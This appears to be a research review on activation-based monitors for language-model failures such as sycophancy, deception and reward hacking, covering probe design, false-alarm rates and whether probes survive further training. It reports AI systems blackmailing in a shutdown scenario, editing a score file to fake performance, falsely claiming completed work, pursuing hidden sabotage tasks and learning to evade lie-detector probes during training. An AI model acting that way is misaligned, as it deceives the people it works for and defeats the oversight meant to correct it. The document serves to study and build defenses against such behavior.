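Two of Duszenko's results are also hard to explain by variety alone. All four models answered questions from the same science exams, so the number of subjects can't easily explain why the same calculation gives 4.4 kinds of correct anchor for Llama but only 1.4 to 1.8 for the others. And if sycophancy were uniform only in its wording, a text classifier should do as well as a probe, but in Llama it does much worse.

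### General and narrow solutions in training

Broad misalignment suggests that the asymmetry may depend on what is easiest to learn in training. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by learning to act like someone who means harm. The second may be easier if the pretrained model already contains a latent misaligned persona, as the persona-feature explanation holds, because training would only have to strengthen it. But no single change would make a model right about medicine, history and law, so correct behavior stays spread out in the activations.

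A simple calculation shows how an existing feature gains the advantage. Suppose fine-tuning can change a model's output by strengthening either a general feature or a narrow one, and the output responds to them with gains a and b respectively. A step of gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its gain, and that change is multiplied by the same gain again when it reaches the output, so the two contributions are in the ratio a² to b². If the output responds twice as strongly to the general feature, that feature supplies 80% of the change in output. When the bad examples cover several subjects, the general feature has a further advantage, because every example strengthens it and only some strengthen any one narrow feature.

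There is good evidence that such features exist before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that most effectively steers the original model toward misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it activates most on those that try to change the assistant's persona. The paper calls it a "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

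*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas used in jailbreaks. Steering a single feature could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

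These results show that shared features can drive the behavior, but not that the general solution is easier to learn. One could test this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same bad advice and penalizing one of them for changing its behavior elsewhere. If the general solution is easier, the penalized copy should need more training, or larger changes to its weights, to fit the advice equally well.

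*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. The cycles don't rule out a shared persona, because a feature that training can easily turn up and down might produce them. But any study that compares good and bad training data needs to match response lengths first.

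The default assistant persona is a general solution for good behavior, which is a deeper problem for the claim that no such solution exists. Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning also weakens features for safety and for the assistant's identity, so good behavior has readable features too. The explanation may account for why some broad failures are compact, but it gives no clear reason why good character should be less compact, and it doesn't apply to a wrong answer from a model that is otherwise in character.

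### Routine processing and deliberate misconduct

Anthropic's workspace paper suggests a further possibility, although it doesn't present it as an explanation of the asymmetry. The researchers looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They measured how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. Leaving out a rescaling step, the method scores every token in the vocabulary as

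scores = W_U J_ℓ h

where W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction that makes the model more likely to say one particular token at some point. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active, and combinations of so few make up what they call the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

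Only some tasks depend on the J-space. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". The model said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width with no sign of a character count in the J-space, though the count appeared there when a question required it.

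From this one can build an explanation of the asymmetry:

1. Routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space, while flexible reasoning depends on it.
2. Correct behavior is usually routine, but deliberate misconduct requires the model to weigh unusual options.
3. Concepts in the J-space have consistent directions.

So deliberate misconduct is easier to read.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for premise 3. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, they need one standard direction for it, much as parts of a program need a common interface. A concept that passes between only two circuits doesn't need a standard direction. Nanda also reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6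 27B. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

The paper's case studies do show words related to misconduct in the J-space. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared before the model had written anything, along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13. In another case, a model that was supposed to improve a performance score edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false values.

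None of this tests the explanation. The paper establishes premise 1 and gives examples of misconduct that fit premise 2, but it doesn't compare how well failures and correct behavior stand out from a neutral class. The researchers counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" on 40 ordinary coding requests, and found many in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks and almost none in a normal model. They didn't do the same count for words about honest work.

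Good behavior also appears in the J-space. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the model's J-space contained "dangerous" and "WARNING" while it was still reading the message. At 1,000 mg, a standard dose, it contained "safe". The researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task. Afterward, words like "honest" and "ethical" appeared even without an interruption, and the model's dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for those words raised the score back to 0.22. Deliberate honesty can therefore be as visible as deliberate deception, so the J-space supports a contrast between deliberate and automatic behavior rather than between good and bad behavior.

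Failures can also be automatic. The researchers warn that well-practiced misconduct might bypass the J-space just as line breaking does, and giving in to a user may be a habit of this kind. Information outside the J-space can also still be readable. The model uses the character count to break lines, so its activations must contain that count, and a linear probe reads the whole activation, including the nine tenths outside the J-space. The explanation might predict which behaviors a word-based method will reveal, but it doesn't explain well why linear probes would detect a failure more easily than the correct behavior.

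### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations are compatible with each other, so the useful question is how much each contributes. One model and one kind of failure would be enough to find out. Take Duszenko's Llama model and a set of science questions on which users suggest wrong answers. Use equal numbers of sycophantic anchors, correct anchors and neutral sentences, with a much stricter definition of "neutral", and keep each conversation on one side of the train-test split. If the gap disappears at this point, there is nothing left to explain. If it remains, change one thing at a time:

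- **Confidence.** Compare questions that the model barely knows with questions it always gets right.
- **Frequency.** Fine-tune a copy to give in almost every time, so that correct replies become the exception.
- **Variety.** Use questions from one narrow subject and have the model reason in a fixed format.
- **Persona.** Remove the directions of known persona features from the activations before training the probes.
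- **J-space.** Remove the J-space part of each activation in the same way.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap.

| Change | Suppression | Economy | Variety | General trait | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | Grows | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Giving in becomes the default | Same or smaller | Reverses | Same | Same | Shrinks or reverses |
| One subject, one format | Same | Same | Disappears | Same | Same |
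| Persona features removed | Same | Same | Same | Disappears | Same |
| J-space removed | May shrink | Same | Same | Same | Disappears |

The economy and workspace explanations make similar predictions when giving in to the user becomes the default, since resisting would then be both rare and deliberate. Removing the J-space distinguishes between these two explanations. Removing it could also weaken a suppression signal, because words of conflict such as "BUT" appear in the J-space. However, only the suppression explanation predicts that the gap grows with confidence.

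The choice of the Llama model matters because its gap is large, at 13.5 points. With 1,000 test examples of each class, all from separate conversations, and accuracies around 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the gap and about 2 points for a change in the gap, so the experiment could only detect a change of around 4 points or more. In Falcon or Qwen-7B, the entire gap could disappear without the experiment detecting it.

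## What the asymmetry means for the design of monitors

A monitor checks a model's activity as it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Developers have to build monitors without knowing which of these explanations is right.

One design uses a separate probe for each failure the developer lists, trained on labeled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, presents probes for a single failure, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Another design looks for signs of correct behavior in the activations and raises an alarm when they are missing, so it requires examples of every kind of correct work the model does. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary activations look like and flags unusual ones. It requires no labels, but training it takes a large sample of ordinary activity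 with few failures in it.

### What each design can catch

The ten-axis example shows how the designs compare if correct behavior is diffuse. Every failure shifts the activations by 3 along the same axis, and every correct reply shifts them by 3 along one of ten others. We set each detector to flag 2% of these correct replies, then add a failure and a kind of correct reply that the developer never saw, each of which shifts the activations by 3 along a new axis. The table gives the share of replies that each detector flags.

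| Detector | Known failure | New failure | New kind of correct reply | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named failure | 83% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Correct behavior, one direction | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Correct behavior, ten directions | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Anomaly | 23% | 23% | 23% | 2% |

The named-failure probe needs a threshold of 2.05 to flag only 2% of correct replies. Known failures score 3 on average, so it catches Φ(3 − 2.05), or 83%, of them. A new failure scores 0 on average, the same as a harmless reply. If the probe does not flag a reply, we learn only that it detected no failure on its list.

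A probe that detects correct behavior along a single direction performs badly, because correct replies average only 0.95 along it. Using the largest of the ten coordinates works better, but the developer then has to know all ten kinds of correct reply. Both versions also flag neutral text, which isn't wrong but lacks the signal they detect.

The anomaly detector in the table ignores the ten familiar axes and measures the length of the rest of the activation, which here has 20 coordinates. In the full 4,096-dimensional space, noise would nearly hide the shift, and the detector would catch less than 3% of failures. A developer can discard most of the coordinates to reduce the noise, but may discard the one that marks the failure.

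In every row, the figures for a new failure and a new kind of correct reply are the same because the example treats both as shifts along an unfamiliar axis, but the problem is real. Suppose that out of 10,000 replies, 10 are failures and 200 are correct but unusual, such as an odd but working fix for a bug. A perfect anomaly detector would flag all 210, and 200 of its alarms would be false. In practice, new failures may be easier to catch if they share features with known ones, as the work on misaligned personas suggests.

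If the roles are swapped and correct behavior is the compact side, a single probe for correct behavior would catch 83% of failures, including ones that nobody had thought of. This may be closer to how honesty works, since Yuan et al. and Mahadik and Skapars both found honest activations more alike than deceptive ones. Activation capping already relies on a similar idea, because it acts when a model moves too far from its default persona. A developer should therefore find out which side is compact for each behavior before choosing a monitor design.

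### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good probe for a specific failure can raise mostly false alarms if that failure is rare. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) provides figures that illustrate this. The researchers gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure with misleading notices, broken tools or search limits. Another model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The paper calls this kind of explicit false claim falsification.

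A logistic probe was trained on the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe separated falsifying Gemini trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one task) from the rest with an AUROC of 0.979. It therefore measures how GLM processes a false report, which may differ from Gemini's internal state when it wrote the report.

Now suppose that a monitor with the same error rates checks 10,000 items, of which 10 are falsifications.

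| False positive rate | Falsifications caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 2 | 100 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 6 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |

At a 2% false positive rate, someone would have to check about 35 false alarms for every true one. Lowering the rate to 1% makes this ratio worse, because it halves the false alarms but removes two thirds of the true ones. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.06% for half of the alarms to be true while the probe still catches 56.8%.

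The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the failure is. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 25% of the tasks with a clear verdict, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 1.7%. At those rates, with the 2% threshold, about nine in ten alarms would be true for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about one in three for GPT-6 Astra. A monitor whose alarms are mostly true in a stress test can therefore give mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where failures are rarer.

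This arithmetic treats the two error rates as if they shared a unit, which they don't. Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate on single turns but counted detections by trajectory, and trajectories average 16 turns. If false alarms hit turns independently, the share of harmless trajectories with at least one would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

or nearly 2,800 false alarms in 10,000 trajectories. But the AUROC seems to rule this out, assuming that it compares whole trajectories. An AUROC of 0.979 means that a harmless trajectory outscores a falsifying one in at most 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold, the probe misses 43.2% of falsifying trajectories, and every harmless trajectory above the threshold outscores all of those. If f is the share of harmless trajectories above it, then

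0.432 × f ≤ 0.021

so f is at most 4.9%. The false alarms probably cluster in a few trajectories, and the number per 10,000 is below about 490. The detection rates are uncertain too. With only 37 falsifying trajectories, 56.8% means 21 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 71%.

Adding failures to the list can also make a monitor less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (talking around it), and raised an alarm if any of the three probes fired. The AUROC fell to 0.943, and the share of deceptive trajectories caught at the 2% setting fell to 35.9%. Some loss is unavoidable because each extra probe adds false alarms. In the ten-axis example, a developer who uses 20 independent probes and wants a total false positive rate of 2% has to run each at about 0.1%. Each probe would then catch 47%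 of its failures instead of 83%.

### Training on a handful of failures

Rarity also limits the training data, since a developer may have thousands of examples of good behavior but only a few confirmed failures. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under these conditions on detecting spam emails and on detecting lies in the MASK benchmark. They trained the probes on one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

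Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared. A simple calculation shows why extra negatives help but can't replace positives. If both classes are equally noisy, the squared noise in a difference in means is proportional to

1/positives + 1/negatives

The sum of the reciprocals of the two class sizes is 0.4 for five examples of each class, 0.2006 for five positives and 1,750 harmless examples, and 0.2 for ten of each. Adding an almost unlimited supply of harmless examples to a small balanced set therefore helps about as much as doubling the set.

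Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new spam based on the real emails. Doubling the positive examples with this synthetic spam improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by ten or more made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote the spam. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives.

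These results are encouraging for named-failure probes, but the title overstates them a little. On a different kind of spam, text messages, probes trained with all the negatives had a slightly higher AUROC than probes trained on balanced data, but caught fewer positives at a 1% false positive rate. A rare failure may also be a less familiar concept than spam.

The method should work best on a compact failure, because a few examples will point in roughly the same direction. If a class has ten equally common kinds, five random examples cover only about four on average. A developer building a detector for diffuse correct behavior would have plenty of examples, but would still have to make sure they included every kind.

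Having few examples also makes it hard to tune a probe. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in the same Llama model. The best layer, and the best way to combine scores from different tokens, depended on the behavior. A developer therefore has to tune each probe separately, which uses up examples of failures that could have gone into training.

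In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples in the sycophancy data, the model agrees with a user who is right. This is a useful precaution, because a probe that only detects agreement will misclassify those examples. For any named failure, the harmless examples should include the correct behavior that looks most like it.

If a developer can describe a failure but has no examples of it, single neurons may help detect it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training a probe. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

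### Many narrow probes or one broad one

Natarajan and colleagues found that their deception probes fell into four clusters, so they advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they fear most and build a probe for each. A single probe chosen for its average performance raised the mean AUROC by only 0.032 over the standard probe, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. On their synthetic scenarios, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the probe for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But many probes did well on some of these scenarios, so part of what they detect seems to be common to several types of deception.

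Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much more success with one broad detector. They trained it on knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. Their full training set has about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Each falsehood contradicts either a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on which model is under test.

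Researchers tested the detector on agents with a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied both answers, "Yes" and "No", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two. On 14 scenarios from a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena, the AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Detection improved with more training data.

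The comparison wasn't quite even, because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, whereas the agent's activations may carry traces of the hidden instructions in it. But a probe that only detected those instructions would have done poorly, because it would also have flagged the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as harmless.

In another experiment, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no text monitor could have told them apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

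Natarajan and colleagues' results don't contradict this. Their probes were linear, and each was trained on about 200 simple facts under one pair of instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens. It can recognize different falsehoods by different features, so its success doesn't show that the falsehoods share a direction. One detector can cover a diffuse class if it has enough capacity and data.

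Even the broad detector has a specific target, so it won't catch an agent that misleads people with true statements. In BashArena, a sabotage test with long episodes, general questions also produced false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. A developer with enough data should probably start with a broad detector, then add narrow probes for serious failures it misses.

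### Cheap probes backed by a stronger classifier

A monitor that raises 500 false alarms can still be useful if a second check can separate them from real failures. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately described production systems in which a probe screens all traffic and passes doubtful cases to a larger classifier. Probes suit the screening stage because the model has already computed the activations, so scoring them takes almost no extra compute.

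At a 5% false positive rate, the AgentDecept probe would send the classifier all 10 falsifications along with 500 harmless items. If the classifier catches 90% of the falsifications, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items, and makes errors unrelated to the probe's, it will raise 9 true alarms and 5 false ones while processing only about 5% of the traffic. The screening probe should therefore have a loose threshold, even though most of its alarms will be false.

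Anthropic's probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and averages its scores over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that combines the probe's score with a classifier's. The two scores combined did better than either alone because their errors only partly overlapped. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%, and used a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange.

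Google DeepMind's main difficulty was long inputs. A linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in long texts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that took the highest average over any ten-token window missed 3%. Passing 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced fewer errors than running Flash on all of it.

These systems are built to detect misuse by users who want help with weapons or hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own failures. A cascade also can't make up for failures missing from the probe's list, because the probe passes them to the classifier only as often as it passes harmless items, however capable the classifier is.

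There are two reasons for caution about replacing the classifier with an automatic correction that steers the model away from whatever the probe detects. The first is that attempts to correct factual errors by steering have failed. The second is that, in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the direction that detected a behavior best was often not the one that steered it best. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector and the difference in means gave the better steering direction, while for sycophancy the reverse was true.

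### Turning activations into text

Some methods describe an activation in words, so the developer doesn't have to list failures in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average error small:

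error = |h − reconstruction(z)|²

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of the passage that produced the activation, then penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor recovers about 30–40% of the variation in activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

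The method can reveal problems that nobody would have built a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The descriptions also showed cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. In an exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators that used the method found the cause more often than those with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

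The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a specific king when the text only mentions his dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Looking for recurring claims helps an investigator reading for themes, but a monitor might have to act on a detail.

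The training objective could also lead the verbalizer to leave out the failure a monitor needs to detect. In the ten-axis example, a failure accounts for only about 0.2% of the squared distance between an activation and the reference average, so a description that omits it would be almost as good for reconstruction as one that includes it. Real failures may account for a larger share, but a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the text mentions them.

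A list is still needed to some extent, since someone has to decide which descriptions are worrying. A model that suspects it is being tested, for instance, hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. If another model makes that decision for every reply, it will have false positives too, and because failures are rare, even a low false positive rate could mean that most flagged replies are false alarms. The compute required is a further obstacle, because the verbalizer is a full-sized model that has to write a passage for each activation.

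*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants better monitors that read activations. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. For now, written descriptions of activations are safest to use where a mistake would do little harm, such as helping an investigator choose which transcripts to read.

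## Whether the signal survives training

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, but developers keep training their models. Most of that training doesn't use the probe and has another goal, such as better answers, but sometimes the probe's score is part of the reward. The next model may also be larger, which changes the activations even if the training method stays the same.

If a sycophancy probe flags fewer responses after training, the model may have stopped giving in to users. Or it may still give in, but its activations may show this in a way the old probe misses, or may no longer show it. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher must measure how often the model fails, how well the old probe detects the remaining failures, and how well a probe trained on the new model detects them.

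| Outcome | Failures | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior is gone | Rare | Few cases to test | Few cases to test |
| The old probe misreads the information | Still common | Poor | Good |
| The information is gone | Still common | Poor | Poor |

A poor new linear probe doesn't quite prove that the information is gone, because a nonlinear one might still find it.

### Training that ignores the monitor

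Training usually rotates the direction that a probe relies on, but a moderate rotation has little effect on the probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to continue text. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models trained from the same base model, a chat model and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set and −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

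If the direction turns by an angle θ and the noise is equal in all directions, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.983 to 0.967. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, slightly more than the 82–86% that rotation alone would have left. However, these probes detect a property of the user's request rather than a failure by the model, and they also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful in one collection.

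Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that earned it a high reward, may rotate directions further. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions of the direction had a cosine of about 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. Probes trained separately on each version of the model had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was intact, but this doesn't show whether the probe trained before reinforcement learning would have worked afterward. The distinction is also easy to detect, since a classifier that sees only the words reached 0.99.

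It is hard to say how typical such a large rotation is. In the reinforcement-learning models that Tsatsos checked, activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, whereas in Nabi's model the average was only 0.49 at the final layer. Nabi used a public model that someone else had trained, so reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between it and its base model.

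*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an intermediate amount of change. It used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active before and after training. Features on both lists made up 71.6% of all the features listed. If the lists are equally long, training replaced about 17% of the original features, though the paper describes the change as 28% turnover. The largest change in any one feature was almost five times as big at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13, which is a reason to place a probe in the middle of the model if the probe has to keep working after further training.

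Whether the signal survives also depends on which token the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text. On the tokens of the text itself, probes transferred between base and fully trained models with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′. At the last token before the answer, even newly trained probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. Some of the linear signal had therefore weakened at that position, which many probes for deception and sycophancy use.

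Persona vectors also move during training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the vectors for traits such as sycophancy in the Apertus model were already distinct after 1.4% of pretraining but kept shifting until near the end. There is less reason to expect a persona vector to track behavior under reinforcement learning than under imitation. To imitate sycophantic text, a model has to represent whatever produces such text. But if it loses reward whenever a judge finds its text sycophantic, it only has to write text that the judge accepts, so the judge's sycophancy score could fall while the projection onto the sycophancy vector stays the same.

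In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) quotes a more worrying result from Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable rewards, without optimizing against a probe. The deception probes' average off-domain AUROC fell to 0.376, below chance.

The standard deviation was 0.261. If that is the spread between the four models, the standard error of the average is about 0.13, and 0.376 is less than one standard error below 0.5. Jayabahu doesn't give the score before training, so the figure doesn't show how far the probes' performance fell. Some of the probes may also be good detectors despite the low average. Four models with AUROCs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.65 would have almost the same average and spread, and the probes for the first two would work well with their signs reversed.

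### How a truth probe can read backwards

A probe can score below chance even if the model has lost no information. To show how, Jayabahu used a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and say the opposite to a rival.

A hypothetical model has two coordinates in its activations. The first, x, is 1 if the secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The second, y, is 2 if the correct answer is 1 and −2 if it is 0.

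| Listener | Secret bit | Answer | Activation (x, y) | Score of ally-trained probe, x + 2y | Score of mixed probe, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

1. A researcher wants a probe for the secret bit and trains it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest.
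2. In those conversations the bit and the answer always agree. The labels for "the bit is 1" and "the answer is 1" are identical, so nothing in the data determines which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.
3. The difference in means is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). The probe therefore uses both coordinates and gives more weight to the answer.
4. With a rival, the answer is the opposite of the bit and outweighs it. The case with a bit of 1 scores −3 and the case with a bit of 0 scores 3, so the AUROC is 0.
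5. If the researcher adds conversations with rivals and labels them with the true bit, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The answer cancels out, and the new probe ranks all four cases correctly.

The activations contained the bit throughout. In this game, the AUROCs for the bit and the answer always add up to 1, so an AUROC of 0 for the bit means an AUROC of 1 for the answer.

Jayabahu found the same pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma 2 9B to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds reached 1.000. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless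 of the bit, the probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. One might expect this difference if the reversal comes from an answer that is always the opposite of the truth.

The mixed probe's perfect score may come from reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit, rather than anything the model worked out. When the model instead had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, mixed probes could still recover it in the later layers, but three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed. Mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they require labeled lies, which a developer may not have.

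Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the result from Taufeeque and colleagues, and the game can't establish that it does. But the possibility of aliasing makes a below-chance score from an old truth probe poor evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

The usual deception probe has a milder form of the same problem, because its labels record which instruction the model received rather than whether the model lied. Suppose the two instructions are used equally often, and a model lies 5% of the time under the honest one and 90% of the time under the deceptive one. The instruction then matches the model's behavior in (95% + 90%)/2 = 92.5% of cases, so few examples can help the probe distinguish lying from being told to lie.

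Retraining the probe also complicates before-and-after comparisons. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 system prompts without changing its weights. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each prompt on conversations with allies, the AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on allies, but the new one scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one scored 0.986.

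So a new probe may perform poorly only because it learned the wrong label, even though the first table suggests that such a result means the information is gone. The old direction isn't always the better choice either. When Jayabahu moved mixed probes from the stated bit to the inferred one in the Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although newly trained probes reached 1.000. A before-and-after study should report both kinds of probe and train them on examples where the candidate labels disagree.

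### Training that rewards a good monitor score

When a probe's score is part of the reward, the model can improve the score by dropping the behavior or by evading the probe. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can shift them across the probe's threshold while the text stays just as bad. If the probe instead reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained can evade it only by changing its text.

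Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a frozen copy. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. A logistic probe on the original model flagged likely lies, and the rewards were:

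- 2 for a lie that the probe missed,
- 1 for the truth,
- −1 for a lie that the probe caught.

If the probe catches a share T of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T

Lying indiscriminately gets a higher average reward than telling the truth only if T, the share of lies the probe catches, is below one third. With a probe that catches 57% of lies, it gets about 0.29, which is less than honesty gets. Yet a model trained by reinforcement learning with such a probe lied in 93% of its replies, so it must have learned which lies the probe misses. With a probe that catches 95%, the trained model lied in 8% of its replies, compared with 22% for the original model.

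The 57% and 95% detectors are the same kind of probe with different thresholds, so a developer can choose between them. A looser threshold catches more lies but produces more false positives. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 91% at 1%, and more than 99% only at a rate above 10%. In this setup a flag just sends the reply to a careful reviewer, so false positives cost money but don't penalize honest replies. A threshold strict enough to limit false alarms in a deployed monitor may therefore be too strict for training.

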